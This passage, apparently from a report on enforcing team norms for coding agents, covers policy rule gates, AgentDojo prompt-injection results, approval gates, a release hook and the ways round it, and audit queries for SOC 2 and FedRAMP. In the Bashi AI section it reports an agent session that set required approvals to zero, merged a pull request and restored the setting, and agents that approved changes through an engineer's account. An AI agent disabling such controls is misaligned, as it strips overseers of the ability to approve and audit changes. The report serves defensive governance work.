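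These checks mostly cover one rule at a time, so two rules that each pass can still deadlock. Suppose one rule blocks deployment to the test environment until the integration tests pass, and another blocks the integration tests until the agent has deployed to the test environment. Each rule could be cleared by a tool outside its guarded set, but the other rule blocks that tool, so the agent can never use either one. Yu, Kim and Choi built such a pair from their own vocabulary, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting an error.

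Rules can also combine to permit too much. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. For instance, if changes of more than 500 lines need a second reviewer, an agent could avoid that review by submitting 1,200 lines in three parts.

### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass every check in the table above and still forbid the wrong action, as one did during development. The telecom policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

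NOMOS detected it by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without a gate. For each pair of rule and tool, it counts how many calls the rule would have refused in successful conversations. A good rule should refuse few of them. This one would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, above the 90% at which NOMOS raises a flag. The same rule also applied to the tool for resuming a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to detach the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the other.

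The test takes little work, since the recordings already exist and the gate needs no model. But a successful conversation can contain violations that the scorer didn't penalize, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The airline rule on confirmation would have refused five of the six bookings in successful conversations. Most refusals of this kind occurred because the agent had made a second change on a single "yes". A replay also can't show how the agent would have responded to a refusal, and it can't test the rules for a tool that no successful conversation used.

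A team could replay its Friday rule over last year's releases in the same way and examine about fifty Fridays at once, many more than a short trial would cover.

### Fewer violations, and fewer finished tasks

To measure the gate's effect, Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a separate set of rules by hand, 16 for the airline and 11 for the retailer, and counted how many of the agent's database changes broke them. Using the gate's own rules would have guaranteed a nearly perfect score.

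| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke a rule | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 2.6% (3 of 116) |
| Retail changes that broke a rule | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |
| Airline tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The rates without the gate depend heavily on how one reads a single clause. If a customer's "yes" covers a whole batch of announced changes, the rates fall to 36.8% for airline and 13.6% for retail. On that reading, the gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%. The agent was also a small model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules even without the gate.

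With the gate, the airline agent made a third as many changes but finished at least as many tasks, because most of its changes without the gate were violations. Neither difference in task completion is statistically clear for a single attempt, though the airline gain is clearer when the agent has to succeed two, three or four times in a row. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different gate on the same airline tasks. Completion rose by 15 percentage points, and the share of conversations with an unwarranted change fell by 19 points.

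Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 concerned two clauses that had never become rules. NOMOS proposed rules from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. A missing rule causes no error message, so somebody has to check the document for clauses without one.

The gate had much greater drawbacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the documents and messages an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu, Kim and Choi wrote a one-page policy for each of its four settings. The table gives results without and with the gate. The tasks in the last column involved no attack.

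| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the loss on Slack, a workplace chat service, makes the agent nearly useless. The main rule lets the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user has named. In banking, users mostly name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. On Slack, a normal request is to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team, so the agent has to find the link by reading messages. An attacker's link also arrives in a message, so the rule doesn't distinguish it from the colleague's.

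Coding agents probably resemble the Slack agent more than the banking one. A developer who asks for a fix to a failing test rarely names the files to edit, so the agent finds them by reading the repository. A rule that allowed edits only to files the developer had named would block most of the work.

### Other ways to check a translation

Four other systems check their rules differently. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that generates guard code, which checks a tool call before the tool runs. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes one in which a model writes Cedar rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known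 ones. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model writes a Python function and the formal conditions that the function must meet.

| System | Check before use | What passing establishes | What the team still has to trust | Model needed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Comparison with the list of tools, then replay | Each rule can work and rarely blocks everything | That the chosen condition means what the clause means | No |
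| Guard code | Tests that a model derives from the policy | The code is right in the tested cases | The tests | No |
| Cedar rules | Cedar's analysis tools, then a model as critic | The rules are valid and free of detected contradictions | The critic's reading of the policy | No |
| FORGE | Each requirement has a rule, and each rule has a source | Nothing formal about the translation | The translation and the record of events | No |
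| VeriGuard | Tests, then a mathematical proof | The function meets its formal conditions | The conditions, and the model that supplies the arguments | Yes |

Guard code is the closest to ordinary programming. Yu, Kim and Choi describe a system that rewrites the code until it passes tests built from a model's examples of compliance and violation. If the model misreads a clause, the error can end up in both the code and the tests. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a product component that generates guard code from a company's policies and reuses it on later runs.

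For the Cedar system, one model drafts the rules, Cedar's tools check them for errors and contradictions, and a second model judges whether they match the written policy. Mondl and colleagues tested it on an artificial policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Another group had already coded 23 of those rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks in which the hand-coded rules had been active. The agent tried to change a record in 86 of the runs, and the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of those runs.

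They take this as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy. They did not measure whether an agent could still do its job, so it may also mean that the rules are too strict. They do warn that developers tend to switch off protections that get in the way. Cedar evaluates each request without memory of earlier ones, so norms that span several actions would need a separate record of those actions.

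FORGE keeps such a record by storing messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A rule can then block only those emails that go outside the company and depend on both an untrusted document and a secret file. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that when a model writes the rules, "the translation itself carries no formal guarantee". They do guarantee that a forbidden action won't run, provided that every relevant action passes through FORGE and the recorded facts are accurate.

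With three stronger models on τ²-bench, FORGE raised task completion from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. On AgentDojo, where the agent also received a repeated reminder of the user's request, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

VeriGuard offers the strongest check on the code. It proves that if certain facts hold before the function runs, others will hold afterwards. But a model still reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments. If the model extracts the wrong recipient from a message, the function will work as proved but approve the wrong action. In Miculicich and colleagues' tests on a benchmark of attacks, VeriGuard reduced the success rate to zero with all four models. A simpler defence, in which a model judged compliance directly, also reached zero, though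 the agents then completed fewer tasks on average. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the proof.

A company can also have a model check each call against the policy instead of translating the policy into code, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) does. Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt this design and compared it with their own gate. They found no clear difference in completed airline tasks, but conversations took 74% longer with the rebuilt design. When they used a smaller local model as the checker, the agent was clearly less reliable over repeated attempts.

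### What a proof leaves open

A proof can show that code matches its formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the organization meant. For example, a team could prove that its Friday rule matches its specification, and the rule would still allow releases just after midnight.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) had a model draft rules in Lean for three τ²-bench policies, then corrected the 45 rules by hand. They proved that the program evaluating these rules follows the rules' formal meaning exactly. But two of the rules are stricter than the original policies, and 164 of the calls the system stopped broke only those two. The proof can't reveal this mismatch because its specification is the rules themselves, not the original policies. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the rules they reviewed.

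*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much a person has to review. A model writes a formal specification, then the checking code, then a proof that the two agree, so a person needs to compare only the specification with the policy. This saves work if the specification is much shorter than the code, although the policy itself can be wrong.

On the telecom tasks, checks generated from the policy raised the agent's score from 32% to 42%. After Bhat and colleagues studied some of the agent's runs and added the rules they found, the score rose to 71%. In one case, the policy allowed a customer to add at most 2 GB of data, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. This requirement came from a benchmark rather than a company, but companies also write "at most" when everyone involved knows the usual amount.

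A rule can pass the checks of form and the replay but still misstate the policy, as the NOMOS rule for basic economy did. The airline policy prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but lets customers change the cabin while keeping the same flights. The agent uses one tool for both, and the rule guards that tool, so it also blocks permitted upgrades. The hand-written rules that Yu, Kim and Choi used for scoring contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. The researchers found it only when they had another model review individual refusals and then compared its verdicts with the records.

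*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule engine can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends measuring how many rules the tests exercise, deliberately introducing errors into a rule to see whether they are caught, and using scenarios written by people who did not write the rules. The last seems the most useful for catching mistakes of meaning, though the basic-economy case is a warning that two people can misread the same sentence in the same way.

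Sometimes a policy has no settled meaning to translate. When the reviewing model and the hand-written rules judged the same 160 database changes, they agreed on about half. The reviewing model was plainly wrong in many of the other cases, but over half of the disagreements arose because the policy's wording was unclear, for example about whether one "yes" covers several changes. A translator can't settle such questions, so the company has to, much as the senior engineers in Garg's example had to agree on what counts as critical.

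### From airlines to engineering teams

Nearly all of this evidence comes from customer service, banking, office assistants and medical records. The clearest exception is a case study in which Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE with a coding agent in the editor VS Code. FORGE blocked `git push`, the command that sends changes to the shared repository, until a static-analysis tool and a secret scanner had checked every recent edit. After a refusal, the agent could run the missing scan and try again. The case study shows that the method can express an engineering norm about the order of several actions, but not how often a model would translate such norms correctly.

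The closest measurements for engineering cover the generated scripts that Voria and colleagues inspected and the checks that ContextCov generated. Some of each were faulty, and neither study established whether a closed vocabulary, a majority vote or a replay would have removed the faulty ones.

The transfer is likely to be difficult. An airline agent has 14 tools, such as `cancel_reservation`, and each does one thing. A coding agent does much of its work through a shell, a single tool that can run the tests, rename a column or delete a database, so comparing a rule with its list of tools reveals little. LEANGUARD blocks calls whose effects it can't model, including general shell commands, which would prevent a coding agent from doing much of its work. A team could replace the shell with narrower tools for risky actions such as releases, but it would need someone to build them.

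Somebody would also have to write the vocabulary of conditions that the rules use. Many teams could share a condition such as "the tests have passed since the last edit", but "the database team has agreed" depends on who is in that team and where they record their agreement. None of these studies measures how long it takes to prepare such conditions for an engineering team, or how many of the team's norms they would cover.

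The schema norm would also be hard to replay. If engineers have always gotten the database team's approval in a hallway or a chat thread, the repository has no record of it. In a replay, the rule would then reject nearly every past schema change, including the ones that followed the norm.

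## Approval gates and change management for agents

Enforcing a norm such as "the database team must agree to schema changes" requires an *approval gate*, a point where work stops until a named person or role has agreed. The gate checks a record of that agreement, which must be specific enough that nobody can use it for anything else.

### What an approval must fix

| An approval must fix | Otherwise |
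|---|---|
| Who approved | The agent, or the person who asked for the change, can approve it |
| Which exact version | The agent can make another edit after the approval |
| Which environment | Somebody can use the approval for a test release to release to customers |
| How long it lasts | An agent can use last month's approval during a freeze |
| A record the agent can't write to | The agent can create the approval itself |

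A commit identifier is a safer way to identify a version than a release number such as "2.4", which somebody can attach to different code. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, calculates the commit identifier from the content, so any edit produces a new one.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reports how often code changed after approval at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead and which builds credit-analysis software largely with agents. GitHub attaches each approval to a commit, and on the startup's protected branches it withdrew the approval if the code changed afterwards. In under three weeks, it withdrew 106 approvals from 84 of 332 pull requests. Many of these changes were probably harmless. 29 of them only brought a branch up to date with the main one, and one engineer said that approving again after an update that left the proposed change the same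 took "close to zero effort".

An approval also needs to expire, because the same code can be safe to release on Tuesday and unsafe on Friday evening. A team might set approvals to expire at the end of the day or when a freeze begins.

Finally, an approval has to be unconditional. An engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes instead of approving.

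### Anthropic's release gate

Anthropic publishes a release gate for Claude Code, using an insurer's customer portal as its example. The portal has three environments: development, staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and production. Each has its own deployment server with a release tool. When the agent calls one of these tools, a hook runs a short script that decides what happens:

| Target | What the script finds | Decision |
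|---|---|---|
| Development | No check needed | Allow |
| Staging | The release comes from the automatic pipeline on the main branch | Allow |
| Staging | Anything else | Ask the person running the session |
| Production | An approved change ticket for this version | Allow |
| Production | No ticket, an unapproved one, or one for another version | Refuse |
| Any other server | No rule exists | Refuse |

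Suppose the agent tries to release version `4f2c9e1` to production without a ticket:

1. The script refuses, and the model receives a message explaining where to open a ticket, who has to approve it and what to do next.
2. Somebody opens the ticket, and the release manager approves it for `4f2c9e1`.
3. The agent calls the release tool again with the ticket number.
4. The script looks the ticket up in the company's change system, finds that it is approved for that version, and allows the release.

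If the agent edits the code between steps 2 and 3, the new version has a different identifier, so the ticket no longer matches and the script rejects the release again. Claude Code also blocks the release if the script can't start or takes too long.

The script checks the ticket's status and version, but not whether the approver also requested the change, which environment the ticket covers or when the approval expires. The company's change system has to handle the missing checks, or the team has to add them to the script. Anthropic also warns that the gate works only if the agent can't write to the records the gate reads. If the agent opens tickets, its account must not be able to approve them.

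Staging works differently because the approver is the person running the session. When the script returns "ask", Claude Code pauses and asks that person whether to proceed. In a non-interactive run, such as an overnight pipeline job, Claude Code refuses the call because nobody can answer, and treating silence as consent would defeat the gate. The script therefore lets the pipeline release the main branch to staging without asking, since somebody has already approved the merge into that branch. A ticket avoids the problem because the release manager can approve it from somewhere else before the agent tries again.

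Anthropic states three limits:

- **The branch name can be false.** The script learns which branch it is on from a value that the pipeline normally sets. An engineer could set it by hand in their own session, but would only skip a question that they would have answered themselves.
- **So can the server's name.** The script tells the environments apart by name, and whoever adds a server chooses its name. A server called `deploy-dev` could point at production. Anthropic recommends that the production server check the ticket too.
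- **The engineer controls the script's surroundings.** The script runs with the settings of the session that starts it. An engineer who changes those settings can change the script's answer, and even get it to allow a production release.

A check in the production server would also largely deal with the last limit, because that server doesn't run inside the engineer's session. The hook is still useful for explaining the rule to the agent early. Anthropic suggests installing the hook through company-wide settings that engineers can't switch off.

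### When one person controls both sides

*Segregation of duties* requires that someone other than a change's author approve it, so that nobody can push a change through alone. Code-hosting sites usually enforce this by checking that the author and approver have different accounts. That worked fairly well when each account stood for one person, but an agent can now write or approve changes through a developer's account.

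Bashi AI has three engineers. One of them, Manji, ran many Claude Code sessions at once through a single GitHub account. The company required each change to be approved from an account other than the author's. From 3 to 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, met this rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account, and 57 of those 71 changes also carried markers of an agent's work. GitHub's records show each of these approvals as one colleague approving another's change.

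Manji had personally made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which. Nobody can now tell which of the 71 approvals reflect a person's decision, which is a problem for a company preparing for an audit.

The agents could also change the rule itself. On 29 September, an agent session ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds into working branches that the rule didn't cover. For six of them, the approval was for an older version, and tests on the new version had not started. The tests later passed, and the combined change received a new approval before it reached the main branch.

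Whether a review separates duties depends on who controls the reviewer. Suppose an engineer called Ana has an agent write a change, and Ben is her colleague:

| Who reviews Ana's change | Does this separate duties? |
|---|---|
| A second agent that Ana directs | No, because Ana controls both sides |
| Ana herself | No, because she is approving her own request |
| Ben | Yes |
| Ben's agent, with Ben deciding on its findings | Yes, if only Ben can submit the approval |
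| A shared agent that Ana can't configure | Partly: it can stop Ana, but no second person has agreed |

According to Manji, GitHub applies the principle in the second row to its own coding agent and does not count approval from the person who gave the agent the task.

A reviewing agent can find mistakes even if Ana directs it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews each change in a fresh context, so it doesn't start from the reasoning that led the first agent to its solution. The fresh context makes the review more useful but doesn't constrain Ana, who could tell the reviewing agent to ignore a problem or rerun it until it approves.

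An agent counts as an independent reviewer only if the author can't change its instructions, use its account or pick the verdict that suits them. It also needs something outside the changed lines to check the change against. Both of Manji's colleagues said review mattered when they tested a change this way. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in continuous integration. Two agents that use the same model may share blind spots, so a different model or a separate set of tests probably adds more than another session of the same model. Manji points out that a person who only checks an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

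A team that wants a second person to approve changes has to require it in its settings. Since September 2026, GitHub has allowed its reviewing agent, Copilot, to submit approvals that count towards the required number. Giving agents separate accounts isn't enough to ensure that a person approves changes on GitHub, because the permission that lets an account open a pull request also lets it submit reviews. Manji proposes requiring approval from a code owner, listing only people as code owners, and letting only people change the protection settings. Bashi AI had not yet tried this when Manji wrote.

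### What approval boards did for delivery

Long before agents, many companies sent changes to someone outside the team for approval, usually a change advisory board or a senior manager. In its 2019 report, DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found that external approval was associated with worse delivery performance. It found no evidence that a more formal external process came with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* says that organizations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

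According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. Large batches are more likely to break something, and the cause is harder to find. People far from the work may also not understand what they are approving. DORA recommends that teammates review each change during development, with automated tests to catch problems early. DORA considers this peer review sufficient to satisfy segregation of duties as well.

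These findings are correlations, and the cause could partly run the other way, since a company with frequent outages has more reason to set up a board. But a separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, points in the same direction. It reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or failure rates, although effective change management correlated strongly with availability. So the evidence is against giving every change the same heavy review, not approval itself.

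DORA's newer research is about AI and does not repeat the comparison of approval boards. In *DORA 2025*, Harvey (2025) summarizes its finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) adds that a larger volume of changes leads to instability where teams lack strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) says that testing and change approval have to scale with the extra code, which otherwise piles up in front of manual reviews. Agents will lengthen the queue at an approval board that was already slow when people wrote all the code.

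### What people check before they approve

Approving an agent's code is separate from approving its actions, because a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code that the agent deleted data or read a password.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how carefully they review the agents' code and actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 64 of them (61%) also said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

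The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to review requests less closely.

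Developers in the survey who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. These included destructive commands and changes to production settings. An approval request that shows exactly what will change might therefore get a better review than one that gives only the command, though the survey didn't test this.

It's easy to read too much into the 61%, because it would count a developer who carefully checks every deletion but lets the agent look things up online, which may be a sensible way to work. The figures are also self-reported, and the sample isn't representative, since the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. The survey is good evidence that careful code review doesn't guarantee careful approval of actions, but it doesn't show how much harm results.

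Some of the inattention comes from the volume of requests. If a company's agents make 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to judge, one person would need about 6.7 hours a day to review them. A person with an hour to spare would have 18 seconds for each. Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At two minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 1,000 hours to review every day.

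### Approval tiers by risk

Most organizations can't spend two minutes carefully reviewing every request, so they have to decide which ones a person should review. Suppose a program can handle 150 of the 200 requests, 40 need two minutes of review each, and the 10 riskiest need fifteen minutes each. The total review time falls to 230 minutes, or 3.8 hours, with well over half of it spent on the 10 riskiest requests.

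AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* describes three tiers of approval for changes to agents themselves. A small edit to a prompt needs only automatic checks. A new tool integration also needs a colleague's review. Giving an agent more autonomy, or changing its safety limits, needs the automatic checks and the agreement of several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. The automatic checks run first, so people don't spend time reviewing changes that fail.

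AWS also plans for approvers who don't answer, since people tend to bypass or forget a request that waits for days. It suggests passing higher-risk requests to a backup approver and approving low-risk ones automatically after a timeout. The backup is a good idea, but the automatic approval makes less sense, because a request that can go ahead without an answer probably didn't need an approver.

An engineering team could use similar tiers for its agents' work:

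| Risk | Examples | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A documentation fix, a release to the development environment | Automatic checks |
| Medium | A new service, an ordinary change to program code | Automatic checks and one colleague |
| High | A schema change, a late Friday release, a change to the approval rules | Automatic checks and the named owner, such as the database team |

The low tier resembles ITIL's standard changes. A change's tier should depend more on what a mistake could damage and how easily the team could undo it than on the number of changed lines, since a one-line change can delete a table. The tier should also be based on facts the agent doesn't choose, such as which files the change touches, because an agent that labels its own work could put everything in the low tier.

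The Claude Code team has gone further than most. Wang reports that a program sets the number of human approvers for each pull request at zero, one or two, and that some parts of the code always need human approval. The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but they are the company's account of its own product, and the team was also improving its automatic checks and its ways of undoing mistakes. A company that needs a second person's approval couldn't let the author be the only person involved, because that doesn't segregate duties.

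Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, faster and at a larger scale than people can. He would keep human oversight for long-lasting architecture decisions, security-critical code in regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. The last exception covers many changes in a team that has written down few of its norms, because those changes depend on something that neither the coding agent nor the reviewing agent knows.

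### Whether Amazon required senior sign-off

In March 2026, several news outlets reported that Amazon had introduced an approval rule for AI-assisted changes. The story came from the Financial Times, which had obtained an internal email and a briefing document about recent outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) more cautiously described the sign-off as one of the measures Amazon would introduce at an upcoming meeting.

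Amazon denies this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. By its account, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune also relayed a Financial Times report that an early version of the briefing document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

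Amazon seems to have tightened its approvals in other ways. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" under which engineers needed two reviews and documented changes for about 335 critical systems. The Stack reports that Amazon's cloud business had already made peer review mandatory for production access, after an outage that the Financial Times linked to an AI agent. Neither rule, as reported, applies only to AI-assisted work, so both are compatible with Amazon's denial. The report of a senior sign-off rule remains disputed, so it isn't an established precedent for other companies.

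A rule for "AI-assisted" changes would also be hard to enforce. At Bashi AI, Manji linked 657 pull requests to agents, but only 229 were explicitly marked as such. A gate that relied on these markers would have missed most of the agents' work and given engineers a reason to omit them. A program can much more easily check whether a change touches one of 335 listed systems.

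## Legal and audit requirements written as code

An approval gate may satisfy the team that built it, but customers, auditors and regulators can't watch it work. To show them that it controls its changes, a company needs four things that are easy to confuse:

| | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What the company owes under a law, standard or contract | It must authorize, test and approve its changes |
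| Control | What the company does to meet the requirement | The main branch accepts a change only with passing tests and a second person's approval |
| Test | How somebody finds out whether the control works | A query looks for merged changes that lack either one |
| Evidence | What the company keeps to show the result | The records, the query, its output and the date |

Most legal and audit requirements are too general for a program to check. Baracaldo excludes laws such as the EU's data protection regulation from machine-enforceable policies because someone has to break them down first. A company does this when it chooses its controls, and auditors then check that it follows them. If its policy requires two approvals for every change, an auditor will look for two, even if the standard doesn't specify a number.

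### From a SOC 2 criterion to a query

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on how well a service company protects its customers' data and systems. Business customers often ask for one before they buy software. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and CC8.1 covers change management. Under CC8.1, a company has to authorize, design, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, infrastructure, data and procedures. CC8.1 has no rule about pull requests or how many people must approve a change.

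Suppose a company adopts this control: before a change reaches the main branch, it has a ticket, its final version has passed the tests, and someone other than the person who requested it has approved that version. If the company copies its records into a database, a query can test the control for a whole quarter:

```
select m.id
from merged_changes m
where m.merged_at >= '2026-07-01' and m.merged_at < '2026-10-01'
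  and (
    m.ticket is null
    or not exists (
      select 1 from approvals a
      where a.change_id = m.id
        and a.version = m.final_version
        and a.person <> m.requested_by
        and a.approved_at <= m.merged_at)
    or not exists (
      select 1 from test_runs t
      where t.change_id = m.id
        and t.version = m.final_version
        and t.result = 'passed'
        and t.finished_at <= m.merged_at)
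  );
```

The query lists only the changes that break the control:

| Change | Requested by | Approved by | Tests on the final version | Ticket | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 | Ana | Ben | Passed | Yes | No |
| 812 | Ana, through an agent | Ana, through another agent | Passed | Yes | **Yes** |
| 813 | Ben | Ana | None, only on an earlier version | Yes | **Yes** |
| 814 | Ana | Ben | Passed | No | **Yes** |

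If the requester's name is missing, the query can't confirm that somebody else approved the change, so it lists the change, which is safer than omitting it.

The query catches change 812 only if the database records people rather than accounts. At Bashi AI, a query that compared accounts would have missed the 71 merges whose only valid approval came from an agent session on Manji's account. The table of merged changes also has to be complete. If an engineer pushes code straight to the main branch, there may be no pull request to examine, so the company should compare the table with the versions it released.

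An empty result could mean that every change complied or that the query is broken. To check the query, the company can add a made-up change with no approval to a test copy of the data and confirm that the query lists it. The company should keep the query, the underlying records and the result for the auditor, with a note of what it did about each exception. CNCF calls audit "a byproduct of standard operations" when policies are code. That is true of the records, but the company still has to write the notes.

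### Every change or a sample

Auditors have traditionally tested a control like this on a sample. If a company merged 1,000 changes, 10 of them without valid approval, an auditor who picks 25 at random has a 78% chance of missing all 10. If 50 lacked valid approval, the chance of missing them all would still be 27%. The query would list every one, provided the records are right.

But an auditor who reads 25 changes can notice things the query doesn't check. The approval may have come four seconds after a request to review 2,000 lines, or the approver may have added "with one precondition", as an engineer at Bashi AI did. The ticket may be about something unrelated. So it makes sense to run the query on every change and have a person read the exceptions and a small sample of the changes that passed.

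### Tests of machines, and a format for the paperwork

The query reads the history of changes, so it would miss an engineer who logs in to a production server and edits a file there. Chef InSpec, a tool for writing executable tests of controls, can check how the server is set up:

```
control "production-login-01" do
  impact 0.7
  title "Nobody can log in directly as root"
  describe sshd_config do
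    its("PermitRootLogin") { should eq "no" }
  end
end
```

Root is the account with unlimited powers over a machine. InSpec reads the server's login settings, compares one of them with the expected value and reports a pass or a failure. The identifier and title link the result to the written control, and the impact score shows how important that control is. The same file can run on a thousand servers every night.

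This test reads a settings file, though, and the login program may still be running with older settings. To find out whether the control works, somebody has to try logging in as root. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the US government's rules for assessing cloud services, likewise requires a provider to supply evidence that its firewall rules are in place and separate evidence that the firewall is blocking traffic.

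OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, is a format from NIST, the US standards institute, for the documents that surround such tests. Its main documents are:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Catalog | A full set of controls |
| Profile | The controls selected for a purpose, with any adjustments |
| Component definition | How a product can help to meet controls |
| System security plan | How a particular system meets them |
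| Assessment plan | What the assessors will test, and how |
| Assessment results | What they observed and concluded |
| Plan of action and milestones | Known weaknesses, and when the owner will fix them |

The best-known catalog is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its "controls" are worded as demands, so they are closer to what this report calls requirements. Each has an identifier, such as CM-3 for change control, so a program can trace it from the catalog to the security plan to the finding. OSCAL, NIST's machine-readable format for these documents, doesn't run any tests, so a security plan can be valid OSCAL and still describe an approval step that nobody follows.

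### FedRAMP 20x

The US government is now trying automated evidence on a large scale through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. According to FedRAMP (2025), when fiscal year 2025 began in October 2024, final authorization took over a year and sometimes nearly two, and only a little more than 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new path called 20x. Providers on this path show results for *Key Security Indicators*, which are short statements of outcomes, whereas those on the older path, Rev5, mostly describe their security in prose.

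FedRAMP's *Change Management* (2026) has four of these indicators. The provider logs and monitors changes, makes them by redeploying version-controlled files where it reasonably can, tests them automatically throughout deployment, and keeps reviewing whether its change procedures work. None mentions who approved a change, but FedRAMP links all four to CM-3, which requires someone to review and approve proposed changes.

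For Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. The provider must have verified everything in its application within the previous seven days, and an independent assessor must have finished an assessment within the previous three months. The provider is responsible for the accuracy of the evidence even when an outside tool or adviser supplied it. For the machine-readable parts, FedRAMP has written its own JSON schemas, which are meant to be lightweight.

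The rules took effect for new 20x certifications on 4 July 2026, and FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The count on 3 November 2026 comes from Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*:

| Class | Nearest old level | Full 20x certifications | Pilot certifications |
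|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (a new entry level) | 7 | – |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 (Perplexity) | About 14 |
| D | High | 0 | – |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process. So 20x is open and growing, but it has little track record yet under its final rules.

Authorizations have become much faster, though probably not because of automated evidence. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, estimates the wait at about five weeks, compared with more than a year on average the year before. But by GSA's count (2025), FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations that fiscal year by July, and only four services had come through 20x. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff to the backlog of traditional applications, and its final reviews no longer tried to eliminate every risk. Both changes would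 have shortened the wait without automation.

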